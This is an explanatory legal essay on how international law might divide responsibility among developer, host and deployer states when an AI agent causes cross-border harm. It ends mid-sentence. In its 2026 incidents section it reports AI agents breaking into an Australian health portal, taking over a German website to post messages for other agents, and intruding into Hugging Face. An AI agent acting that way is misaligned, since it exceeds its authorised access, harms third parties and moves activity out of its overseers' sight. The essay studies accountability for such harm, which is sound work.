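# Dividing state responsibility for AI harm when developer, data centre and deployer are in different countries

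## Three countries behind one AI system, and how states are held to account

State responsibility for AI harm concerns which country must answer, and pay, when an AI system damages people or property in another country. This is a matter of international law, the law between states. Victims can also sue AI companies in national courts, under different rules. AI is difficult for international law because a company in one country often builds a system that runs on servers in a second and is used by a business in a third. Each of the three governments may have had a chance to prevent the damage, and each can blame the other two.

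### Training, hosting and deploying

To train an AI model, engineers run a very large body of text, images or other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which shift little by little until the program's output fits the data. Further training gets the model to follow instructions and, increasingly, to act by running commands, using other software and carrying out tasks with many steps under little supervision. A system that acts in this way is an AI agent. Few companies can train a leading model, because the work takes thousands of specialised chips, and most of those companies are American or Chinese. The *Developer state* is the state where the company that trained the model is based and regulated. This holds even if the company rents computers abroad for the training, because the authority that can examine its safety tests and hold back a release is usually in its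 home state.

The finished model is a large file of numbers. Hosting it means keeping that file on servers in a data centre and running it there to answer each request. An agent on a long task may send thousands of requests. Some developers host their own models, and others use cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Both build where they can get electricity, land and chips, and where the connection to customers is fast. The *Host state* is the state on whose territory the servers stand.

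A deployer is a company or agency, such as a bank, hospital or ministry, that puts the model to use. It connects the model to its own data and accounts, writes the model's instructions and decides what the model may access. This takes only a contract and an internet connection, so deployers are found all over the world. The *Deployer state* is the deployer's state, and the *Injured state* is the one where the damage occurs or whose people suffer it.

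The developer, data centre and deployer can all be in one country, but often they are not. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical advice chatbot on a free model from an American company such as Meta. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the firm's liability at home is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled. Tran also describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim went no further, but even this small dispute raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply. Tran expects such harms to become more frequent and more severe, because supply chains cross borders and many states have little capacity to oversee AI. Tran bases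 this forecast on examples and comparisons with other industries, not on a count of incidents.

### The running case

An invented case lets us compare legal answers on the same facts. A company based in state A trains an AI agent. The agent fails a safety test, but A's regulator lets the company release it anyway. It runs on servers in state B. A firm in state C deploys it, and C's regulator allows the firm to give it unrestricted network access. The agent then damages hospitals and the power supply in state V, at a cost of 900 million dollars.

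V would have lost nothing if either A's regulator had held the model back or C's regulator had limited the network access, so both failures were necessary for the loss. V had already lost 600 million dollars when it warned B's government, which ignored the warning. V lost another 300 million afterwards, so B's inaction can have caused at most 300 million of the loss.

To keep the case simple, we assume that all the companies are private, that none acted on a government's orders, and that V did nothing to make its own loss worse. A victim that fails to take reasonable steps to limit damage may be unable to recover the losses those steps would have prevented.

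Dividing responsibility is hard because the losses each state could have prevented overlap. A could have prevented 900 million dollars of loss, C the same 900 million, and B up to 300 million. Those sums add up to 2.1 billion, more than twice what V lost.

### Two routes to payment

V can ask for money from another state on either of two legal grounds. One is responsibility for a wrongful act. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the rules for this ground. The UN General Assembly set up the Commission, a body of legal experts, to write down and develop international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of the text as a statement of existing law.

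Under Article 2, an *internationally wrongful act* has two elements:

- *Attribution.* The conduct must count, under international law, as the conduct of the state.
- *Breach.* The conduct must violate an international obligation that binds the state at that time.

A state's conduct includes its omissions, and the Commission noted that claims over omissions are at least as numerous as claims over positive acts. This helps V, whose complaint against B is entirely about an omission. V need not show that anyone intended harm unless the particular obligation requires intent. A cannot defend itself by arguing that the release was legal under its own law, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether an act is internationally wrongful.

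V has to look outside the Articles for the obligation it claims was breached, because the Articles cover what follows from a breach and deliberately leave out what states must do in the first place. No widely ratified treaty specifies when a government must hold back an AI model or how much network access it may permit, so V would rely mainly on *due diligence*, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states.

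If V proves both elements, Article 31 obliges the responsible state to make full reparation. The Commission took this standard from the Chorzów Factory case of the 1920s, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". Reparation covers damage to the state and to its nationals, so V can claim for a privately owned hospital as well as for a public power grid. The wrongful act must have caused the injury, and the link must not be too remote. Tribunals have asked whether the damage was direct, foreseeable or close enough to the act, and the Commission declined to choose one test. Damage to a hospital network from an agent with unrestricted network access looks foreseeable, but the cost of a factory closing months later because of a volatile electricity market probably does not.

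The other ground is *liability without fault*, a duty to compensate that arises from the damage itself, without proof of a breach or carelessness. States can owe compensation for harm from lawful activities, but the Commission left this out of its Articles. Such a duty needs a separate rule, which for cross-border accidents in practice means a treaty in which states agree beforehand to pay. Under a space law treaty, for example, launching states pay for certain damage from their space objects. States have concluded no such treaty for AI.

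The choice of route changes what V must prove. To sue A for a wrongful act, V must show that the regulator failed in a duty. For that it needs the test results, the regulator's file and some standard of what a careful regulator would have done, and A holds much of this evidence. Under a treaty on liability without fault, V would need to show only its loss and that the agent that caused it came from A, but no law yet provides for this easier claim.

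### Why a company's conduct is normally not the state's

Under international law, a state answers for its own organs and agents, not for everyone who lives or does business on its territory. Otherwise governments would answer for all private conduct, and private people would not really be acting on their own account. A is therefore not responsible merely because A's company built the AI agent. The Articles list the situations in which conduct counts as the state's, and four of them matter for AI.

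Article 4 covers state organs of every kind and level, from a ministry to a town council. If C's army had deployed the agent, the agent's conduct would be attributed to C, however autonomous the software was. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reaches this result for AI cyber weapons because it makes no difference what carried out the individual action. However, the Commission wrote that an act of the state must involve a human being's action or omission, which could matter for a machine that acts unprompted. In the army's case, the human act would be an officer's decision to use the system.

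Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but exercise public powers under the state's law. The Commission's examples include private guards who run a prison. The rule applies only to the public part of the work. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. By the same logic, if A's law had given a private laboratory the power to certify AI models for release, issuing a bad certificate would probably count as A's own act, while the laboratory's commercial consulting would not.

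Article 8 sets a strict test, covering private people only when they act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The United States financed and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for their abuses in general, because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the Commission replied that the tribunal had been dealing with individual criminal guilt, not state responsibility. So government grants, cheap electricity or large public contracts do not make an AI developer's conduct the state's, and even full state ownership is not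 enough by itself.

Under Article 11, conduct becomes an act of a state if the state later adopts it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, they were not at first acting for Iran. The occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leader and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it. If C's government announced that the attack on V was its own, C would be responsible for all the damage the agent caused, though praising the attack would not normally be enough.

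None of these rules covers the private companies in the running case, so the agent's damage is not in itself the act of A, B or C. V can instead attribute to each state its own government's conduct. A's regulator, which is an organ of A, approved the release. C's regulator permitted the network access. B's government received a warning and did nothing. A state that is not responsible for the conduct of private people may still be responsible for failing to take the necessary measures against its effects. In the Commission's example, a host government is not responsible for the private individuals who storm an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to protect the building or regain control of it.

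The most prominent recent use of this reasoning came in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The Court said a state may be responsible for "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private companies' emissions, as quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary from a network of environmental lawyers. The Court did not name any state that had failed to do this. It left each state's responsibility to be assessed case by case, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). The opinion gave private actors relatively little attention overall, according to a comment from the University of Auckland. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) treats this one as consequential because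 others can now argue that a government's inaction on climate breaches the law.

V could borrow part of this reasoning, because the step from a private company's harm to the government's own failure to regulate does not depend on anything specific to greenhouse gases. The duty to regulate would be harder to establish, because states have climate treaties and decades of agreed science about what causes the damage, and V would have neither for AI agents. Its claims against A and C would depend on whether their regulators knew enough and what a careful regulator would have done with that knowledge, so A's failed safety test is a strong fact for V. The claim against B is simpler in one respect, because V told B what was happening.

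### Who owes how much

Suppose two states, X and Y, are both at fault for 100 million dollars of damage in a third state, Z, and a fair division would be 70 million for X and 30 million for Y.

Under *several liability*, each state owes only its own share. Z collects 70 million from X and 30 million from Y. If Y refuses to pay, or no court can hear a claim against it, Z bears the other 30 million itself. Z also needs somebody to settle the shares before it can be sure how much to claim from each state.

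Under *joint and several liability*, X and Y each owe Z the whole 100 million. Z can demand all of it from X, perhaps because X is richer or has accepted a court's authority, and need not prove the 70–30 division. Z cannot collect more than 100 million in total. Once X has paid, it has a right of *recourse*, meaning it can recover Y's 30 million from Y. If Y refuses, X bears that loss.

The two rules can thus leave each state paying the same amount in the end. They differ in who bears the risk that one state never pays, and in whether the victim must argue about percentages before compensation or the wrongdoing states must do so afterwards. Both terms come from national legal systems, and the International Law Commission warned against applying them directly to states.

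There are five main ways to apply these ideas to A, B, C and V. On the most cautious view, each of the three states pays only for the loss that its own lack of care caused. On a stricter view, each state at fault owes V full compensation for the harm it helped to cause, and the states settle recourse among themselves. A treaty modelled on the rules for space launches would make every state in the chain pay without proof of fault. The law could instead direct V's entire claim to one state, chosen in advance, which would answer for the others. Finally, as with nuclear power, the company could pay first, with states providing public money as a backup.

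## Each state answers only for its own lack of care

This is the most cautious of the five positions and the closest to present law. A, B and C would each owe V money only for their own officials' carelessness, not for all the harm their companies cause abroad.

The best argument for this position is that it matches what governments have consented to. For decades they have accepted that they must take care not to let serious harm cross their borders, but they have never accepted a general duty to pay whenever a company on their territory causes an accident abroad. If a court ordered A to pay 900 million dollars without finding that A's government had done anything wrong, A would have good reason to reject the judgment, and other states would have good reason to keep their disputes away from that court.

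The position also makes states pay only for what they could control. Taxpayers ultimately pay a state's debts, and it is easier to justify charging them for a decision their government made, such as letting a company release an agent that had failed a safety test, than for a defect that no regulator could have found. A government that takes proper care owes nothing, which gives it a reason to take care. The standard of care also varies with a state's means. A state with several leading AI companies should employ inspectors who understand their products. Nobody would expect a small state that has only leased land for a data centre to test models, but it can still respond to a warning.

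If all three governments were careful and the agent still did the damage, V recovers nothing from any of them.

### How the duty grew out of pollution disputes

Lawyers usually trace the duty to a dispute over a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down a river valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington state. In a 1935 treaty Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for damage before 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal to deal with later damage. The law reports print the tribunal's two decisions together as the *Trail smelter case* (1952).

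In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States another 78,000 dollars, 62,000 for farmland and other land and 16,000 for timberland. It refused most of the other claims. It found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock or property in the nearest town. Local merchants said they had lost trade because their customers were poorer, but the tribunal called such damage "too indirect, remote, and uncertain" to compensate. It also refused to repay what the American government had spent on investigating the fumes. Neither government had surveyed the forest at the start of 1932, so the tribunal had to estimate the timber damage roughly from older and later surveys. V's losses would be similarly hard to estimate if its hospitals and grid operators had kept poor records of how their systems normally ran.

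In 1941 the tribunal found no damage since October 1937 and imposed permanent controls on the smelter. It also stated the rule that made the case famous, quoted in a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. No state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The case is an odd foundation for a duty of care, though, because Canada had already accepted responsibility for the damage in the treaty, so the tribunal never had to decide whether the Canadian government had been careless.

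The International Court of Justice did have to judge a government's care in the Pulp Mills case of 2010. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the River Uruguay, which forms its border with Argentina, and a Finnish company built one of them. The Court held that Uruguay had broken a 1975 treaty between the two countries by authorising the mills without first informing the river's joint commission. Argentina also argued that the working mill was polluting the river, but the Court found that the evidence did not establish this. Argentina received no money because the Court regarded its finding of a breach as sufficient reparation, and the mill kept running.

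The Court explained that due diligence requires a government to pass suitable rules, enforce them and supervise private operators. The judgment matters beyond that river because the Court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment, a study of the likely effects before work begins, when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. But the Court left each state to decide what the assessment must contain.

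In 2010 Nicaragua sent soldiers and workers into a wetland near the mouth of the San Juan River and dug channels there. In 2015 the Court ruled that the land was Costa Rica's and that Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty. In a joined case, Nicaragua complained about a road that Costa Rica had built on its own bank of the river. The Court declared that Costa Rica should have studied the road's risks beforehand, but granted Nicaragua nothing more because Nicaragua had not proved that sediment from the road did significant harm.

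The Court set the compensation for the wetland in 2018, its first award for environmental damage. Costa Rica had asked for about 2.8 million dollars for lost trees and other benefits of the wetland, and the Court gave it 120,000. It added about 236,000 dollars for expenses such as inspection flights and satellite images, and smaller sums for restoration and interest, for a total of 378,890.59 dollars.

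In these disputes, states paid compensation only when they had agreed to by treaty or had themselves acted on a neighbour's land. Uruguay and Costa Rica failed to take a required step on their own territory, which is the kind of failure V alleges, and they paid nothing because their neighbours could not prove the damage. V could prove damage more easily, because it can show wrecked hospital systems and power cuts, but it would have difficulty proving that careless regulators caused them.

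### What the 2001 prevention articles require

In 2001, the International Law Commission finished both its Articles on state responsibility and a separate set of articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The second set describes what a careful government does before anything goes wrong. States have not turned either set into a treaty.

The prevention articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another state. According to the Commission's commentary, significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must be a real detriment to something like health, industry, property or farming. Risk combines the likelihood and size of the harm, so the articles cover activities with a high chance of causing significant harm or a low chance of causing a disaster. An AI agent that could shut down hospitals might qualify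 even if its developer thought a failure very unlikely.

Article 3 requires the state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent such harm or at least to minimise the risk of it. *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) treats this duty as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as binding. The duty is to make best efforts, so a state that does so has complied even if harm follows.

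Other articles set out the steps this duty requires. The state must require prior authorisation for the activity and base its decision on an assessment of the risk. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. It must consult them about prevention if they ask. They have no veto, but the state must take their interests into account. The state may hold back industrial secrets and information vital to its security, though it must cooperate in good faith and share what it can. In an emergency it must warn them without delay.

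These steps suit a dam or a chemical plant better than an AI model. A plant's neighbours are easy to identify, whereas an agent that anyone can rent over the internet could do damage in almost any country. A could hardly consult every government in the world, and a six-month wait would be very long in an industry that releases new models several times a year. A sensible equivalent might be to publish a summary of the safety tests before release and name an office to answer foreign governments' questions. The articles contain no such rule, so a tribunal would have to reason by analogy.

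A bigger obstacle is that the articles cover only activities that threaten harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to keep out harm from states' monetary, economic and similar policies, but it also leaves unclear how far the articles cover harm caused by software. Suppose that 500 million of V's 900 million dollars is for burnt-out transformers, spoiled medicines and injured patients, and 400 million is for lost records and halted business. The first group looks physical, even though computer commands caused it. The second may fall outside the articles.

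V could reply that data sit on physical machines, and that a hospital without its records is as helpless as one without electricity. It could also argue that the limit defines only the scope of the Commission's text, and that the customary duty may be wider. Both replies are reasonable, but no international court has accepted either for data loss.

### Whether the duty covers digital harm

In 2015 a UN group of government experts set out a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed by computer. Two years later the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, presented a similar duty as binding law. Coco and de Souza Dias count Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the states that have expressed scepticism about such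 a rule. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) lists Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom as treating the duty as voluntary.

Coco and de Souza Dias think due diligence is a standard of behaviour within several older duties, including the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm. Those duties apply to any activity unless states agree otherwise, and states have not made an exception for computers. A government that rejects "cyber due diligence" as a rule would therefore still have to take reasonable steps against serious digital harm, which is why they think governments and scholars have been arguing about the wrong thing.

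This is a persuasive account of how general rules work, since states do not renegotiate their basic duties for each new technology. It is weaker evidence of what states accept, because customary law depends on governments believing they are bound, and several governments with large digital economies doubt that they are. V's case would be much easier if A, B and C had never taken a public position than if one of them had objected for years.

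Much of this debate is also about hostile hackers, whereas the running case is about an accident. The UN norm concerns internationally wrongful acts, and a private company's mistake is not one. The Tallinn rule is wider, because it covers cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The rule has some extra support here because the case involves V's hospitals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 130 scholars and practitioners signed a statement saying that states already have duties to prevent cyber operations from their territory against health care, but it too concerned malicious operations.

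The claim against A also has a geographical weakness. A smelter's smoke comes from where the smelter stands, but the harmful commands in the running case came from servers in B, so a rule about what a state allows on its territory fits B best. For its claim against A, V has to rely on the broader wording of the prevention articles, which also cover activities under a state's jurisdiction or control. A's company needed A's permission to release the model, so in practice it was under A's jurisdiction.

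Several recent works extend the duty to AI. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, published in the online law journal Just Security, argues that states "arguably" must take care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers both malfunction and misuse, and it protects foreign companies and individuals as well as governments. The hedge is justified because the claim rests on the general duty, not on any decision about AI.

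Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against grave harm. If they are right, A could not defend itself by pointing out that experts disagree about how dangerous its agent was. But their argument concerns extinction, and V's loss is far smaller. The Court also held in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach does not shift the burden of proof to the defending state, so V would still have to prove its claim.

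Koh and Walton (2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, after warnings from AI companies' leaders. Koh was once the US State Department's chief lawyer, so he knows how governments treat such claims.

### The incidents of 2026

One example of how governments have behaved so far is an incident in Australia, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs.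 It told the Australian agency on 10 September by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office.

The damage was slight compared with that in the pollution cases. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and described the material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He promised legal consequences, though nobody had yet taken a case of this kind to court (Hall, *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, 2026).

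Australia's reported steps all concerned OpenAI or Australian law. The Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the government had set up a taskforce and planned AI laws for 2027, which may require companies to report breaches. None of these accounts mentions a legal claim against the United States. Australia had an obvious political reason not to make one. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Hall that Australia, a close American ally, wants OpenAI in the country.

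In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a notice board for other agents. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists this incident alongside the Australian one, an intrusion by OpenAI agents into the AI company Hugging Face, and incidents involving early versions of Anthropic's Claude. She wrote on 2 October that all of them had so far been matters between companies, or between companies and governments. By that account, neither Germany nor Australia had turned its incident into a dispute with the United States.

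A claim by Australia would have been simpler than V's in one way, because OpenAI both trained and ran the agent. The United States was therefore both Developer state and Deployer state, and could not have blamed a foreign regulator for the way the agent was set up. The claim would have been weak in other ways. Copying the statistics probably did not cause significant harm, and it had no obvious physical consequences. Australia's main expense was its own investigation. The Trail tribunal refused to award such costs, although the Court's 2018 award to Costa Rica suggests that a government can now recover the direct cost of responding to a wrongful act.

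Australia would also have had to say what American officials did wrong. The best candidate is the 83-day delay between the intrusion and the email. The prevention articles require a state to warn others of an emergency without delay, but a government cannot warn of an emergency it does not know about, and OpenAI itself had no record of the incident until August. Australia would therefore have had to argue that a careful government would have made its AI companies search for such incidents and report them quickly. That is a good argument about what the law should require after 2026, but it is harder to win as an argument about what the law required in June 2026.

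### What care requires of A, B and C, and what V must prove

No tribunal has listed the precautions a state must take with AI agents. Just Security's article offers a starting point: testing before and after release, systems that detect failures, limits on what an agent can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. In the running case, these precautions fall to different governments.

State A's regulator should make developers test for dangerous behaviour and should act on the results. If an agent fails, the regulator might order repairs, restrict the agent to customers who keep it off open networks, or refuse permission. It should also share the results with foreign regulators.

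The failed test shows that A's officials knew of a danger, but V still has to show that the failure concerned the kind of behaviour that did the damage. Failing a test on medical advice, for example, would be weak evidence that the agent might break into a power grid. V also has to show that a careful decision would have prevented the loss. A might argue that a careful regulator would have demanded a small repair and then allowed the release of an agent with the same hidden fault. A holds the documents that could settle this, and may claim that they are industrial secrets.

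State C's regulator should set conditions on how firms use agents that can act on outside systems. It might require limited network access, a complete log of the agent's actions, a person who can stop the agent, and human approval before it acts on critical infrastructure. C's regulator expressly permitted unrestricted access, so V does not have to prove that the regulator failed to notice it.

C's natural defence is that it trusted A, whose regulator had approved the agent. A can reply that it relied on deployers' regulators to limit access. If both defences worked, two careless governments would escape responsibility because each had relied on the other. A tribunal can avoid this by judging each state on what it knew and could have found out. If A kept the failed test secret, C's trust in the approval looks more reasonable, and A's secrecy is a separate fault. If C could have read the result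 and did not look, its defence fails.

Before the warning, **State B** would be expected to have little more than a legal power to order data centres to cut off a dangerous customer and an office that foreign governments can reach at any hour. How much B could have seen without a warning depends on what a host can observe, which is a separate question. After the warning, B should have checked it and acted.

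V must prove that the warning reached an official who could act on it and was specific enough to use, for example by naming the data centre or giving network addresses. The Australian inbox shows how easily a real warning can go unread. V must also allow for the time a careful government would have needed to respond. If another 100 million dollars of damage would have occurred before B could reasonably have stopped the agent, B's neglect caused 200 million of the loss, not 300 million.

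Even if every fault were proved, a tribunal would still have to divide the compensation among the states. Suppose it held B responsible for the full 300 million dollars of loss after the warning and split each part of the loss equally among the states at fault for it. A and C would share the first 600 million and all three would share the last 300 million, so A and C would owe 400 million each and B would owe 100 million. Present law does not require this equal split, which is only one possible method.

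The example shows how much V's recovery depends on proof. If V could not get A's file and the claim against A failed, V would collect 500 million dollars from the other two states, assuming their shares stayed the same, and bear the remaining 400 million itself, even though A's regulator had been careless.

### How a careless state could defend itself

A government could argue that its weak rules were a reasonable choice, perhaps because it wanted to encourage a new industry or because experts disagreed about the danger. The International Court of Justice's judgment in Pulp Mills gives this some support because it left the content of impact assessments to national law. More recent rulings give states less discretion. A commentary from Columbia Law School quotes the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which said that due diligence is not "an obligation which depends largely on the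 discretion of a State". The International Court of Justice agreed in its 2025 climate opinion that courts must assess the duty objectively, considering factors such as scientific knowledge, international standards and the risk of harm.

An objective test of care needs a standard to measure against, and that standard is less settled for AI. Engineers and regulators have had a long time to work out how a careful chemical plant operates, but only a few years with AI agents, and there is less agreement on which tests a model must pass. In the running case, A had a test and ignored the result, which is the easiest kind of failure to prove. V would have less evidence against a neighbouring state that had never required any test. Unless tribunals treat the absence of testing as carelessness in itself, the duty of care would give governments a reason not to require tests.

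V's own conduct could weaken its claim too. The Trail tribunal cited a case in which the US Supreme Court refused Missouri's request to stop Illinois from discharging sewage into a shared river, partly because Missouri did the same. If V's regulator also lets firms give agents unrestricted network access, C will argue that V expects more caution from others than from itself.

A state might also try to avoid responsibility by choosing not to know, because the rule from the Corfu Channel case of 1949 is that a state must not "knowingly" allow harmful acts from its territory. Okwori argues that due diligence includes a duty to monitor, since a state cannot prevent harm from networks it never watches. On this view, a state that chose not to monitor cannot plead ignorance. Okwori acknowledges that such a duty raises problems of privacy and that poorer states may lack the capacity to carry it out.

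Governments can require AI developers and deployers to keep logs, search them for incidents and report what they find. This is less burdensome than reading what everyone does with a model, and it avoids much of the privacy problem. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion in a review of past runs, which shows that a company can find such incidents when it looks. A government that had never asked its companies to look would have a poor excuse for not knowing, and the excuse would weaken with every incident that became public.

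The third and most serious defence is that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Just Security's article accepts that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and that agents' actions may be unpredictable. Chesterman (2026) writes in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

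Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely it is described. Nobody at OpenAI predicted that an agent researching medical spending would break into that particular Australian portal. But after the summer of 2026, it was plainly foreseeable that a capable agent with internet access and few safeguards might enter systems without permission. Courts in many countries require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. If international tribunals did the same, a defence of unforeseeability would be weak for any agent released after these incidents became public, but stronger for a regulator who approved one a year earlier.

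National courts face the same problem when autonomous agents injure people. LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes that they use clear categories, favourable to victims, to decide whether a defendant owed a duty. They would examine the facts in detail only when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty and whether the link to the injury was close enough. A tribunal hearing V's case could likewise accept as a general matter that agents able to act on outside networks pose a foreseeable risk to other states, and then look closely at what A's regulator knew from the failed test.

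Some harm would still go uncompensated. An agent might pass every reasonable test, run under sensible limits and then do something no one had seen before. Under this position, V would bear that loss alone. Defenders can say that international law treats most accidents this way. Critics can object that the companies and their home states earn money from the agents, while V took no part in the decision to release them.

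## Every state at fault owes the whole sum

When V cannot prove that A's regulator was careless, the cautious position leaves V 400 million dollars short, even if V proves its case against C. A stricter position makes each state at fault owe V the full cost of the harm it helped to cause. V must still prove that at least one government failed to take proper care, but once it has proved this against C, it can collect all 900 million dollars from C. C then has to seek A's share from A.

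No general treaty contains this rule. Its supporters derive it from the International Law Commission's Articles and a small number of judgments. The fullest statement is in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020). Scholars and practising lawyers wrote the Principles independently of the Commission, so they are not binding.

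### Separate failures, one loss

Under Article 47 of the Commission's Articles, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the victim may hold each of them responsible for it. The victim may not recover more than it has lost, and a state that pays keeps any right it has to claim money back from the others. But the Commission wrote that Article 47 does not recognise a general rule of joint and several responsibility, and that each state normally answers separately for its own conduct.

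"The same act" has a narrow meaning here. The Commission had in mind states that carry out one operation together, or that act through a shared body such as an authority for a border river. A approved a release, C permitted network access and B ignored a warning. These are three separate acts, so Article 47 does not directly cover them.

V has a better argument under Article 31, the duty to make full reparation. In its commentary on that article, the Commission concluded that tribunals do not reduce compensation because something else also contributed to the harm, unless the victim was partly to blame. A state is responsible for all the consequences of its act that are not too remote, except any part of the injury that it can separate out and trace to another cause. A's and C's carelessness were both necessary for V's entire loss, so on this reasoning the entire loss is a consequence of each.

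The Commission's commentary cites a dispute over looting in the Philippines in 1898. The Chinese crew of the *Zafiro*, a supply ship for the American navy, looted British property. Filipino insurgents and others probably looted some of it too, and nobody could work out who took what. The tribunal held the United States liable for all the damage because the crew had done a substantial part of it. Britain did not have to prove which items the crew took. But the tribunal awarded no interest, because others had clearly done a considerable part of the damage.

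This gives V much the same result as joint and several liability, but it is less satisfactory for a state that pays. The Commission only preserved rights of recourse that might exist elsewhere, and it added that recourse should sometimes be unavailable. If C paid 900 million dollars, no settled rule would oblige A to contribute.

### Why a host state is seldom an accomplice

The servers stood on B's territory, so V might argue that B helped the others. Article 16 makes a state responsible if it aids or assists another state in a wrongful act and knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful. According to the Commission, the assisting state must also intend its help to facilitate the act, and the act must be one that would have been wrongful if the assisting state had done it itself.

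In the typical case, the assisting government knows what it is helping with. When American aircraft bombed Tripoli in 1986, Libya accused Britain of sharing responsibility because some of the aircraft had flown from British bases. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence and did not deny its part in it.

A government with a commercial data centre on its territory usually does not know what the customers are running there. The Commission wrote that a state giving aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will use the aid for a wrongful act. V warned B that an agent was attacking hospitals, but did not mention that the agent had failed a test in A or that C's regulator had permitted unrestricted access. Nothing suggests that B wanted to help either government.

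Article 16 also does not apply here because it covers help to another *state*, and B's data centre was serving a private firm. The rule would matter if B's government had rented its own servers to C's army and knew that the army was using the agent against V. Even then, B would pay only for the consequences of its own help, which might be a small part of the total.

Under the lower standard in Principle 6 of the 2020 Principles, it is enough that the assisting state should have known the circumstances. V would not have to prove intent, which Nollkaemper and colleagues consider close to impossible where governments act in secret. This standard would cover a host that deliberately avoided asking questions, but the assistance would still have to go to a state.

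V therefore does better to rely on B's own failure to respond to the warning. The Commission explained the Corfu Channel case the same way. Albania was responsible because it failed to warn British ships about the mines, not because of the wrongdoing of whoever laid them.

### What the 2020 Principles add

Under Principle 2, states share responsibility when they commit one or more wrongful acts that contribute to an *indivisible injury*. Principle 3 covers a single act that counts as the conduct of several states at once. Principle 4 covers separate acts by separate states, which is V's situation. The acts may breach different duties. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, held both Cyprus and Russia responsible, for different failures, over the death in Cyprus of a young Russian woman who had probably been trafficked.

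The Principles distinguish three kinds of contribution. An *individual* contribution is one piece of conduct that is attributed to several states and causes the injury by itself. Contributions are *concurrent* if each alone would have caused the injury, as when two air forces bomb the same hospital at the same moment. Contributions are *cumulative* if they cause the injury only in combination.

Under the usual test of causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. This test fails for concurrent contributions, because each air force can truthfully say that the other would have destroyed the hospital anyway. For cumulative contributions, Nollkaemper and colleagues propose asking either whether the conduct played more than a minimal role in the harm or whether it belonged to a set of acts that were together sufficient to cause it. A's approval and C's permission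 pass both tests.

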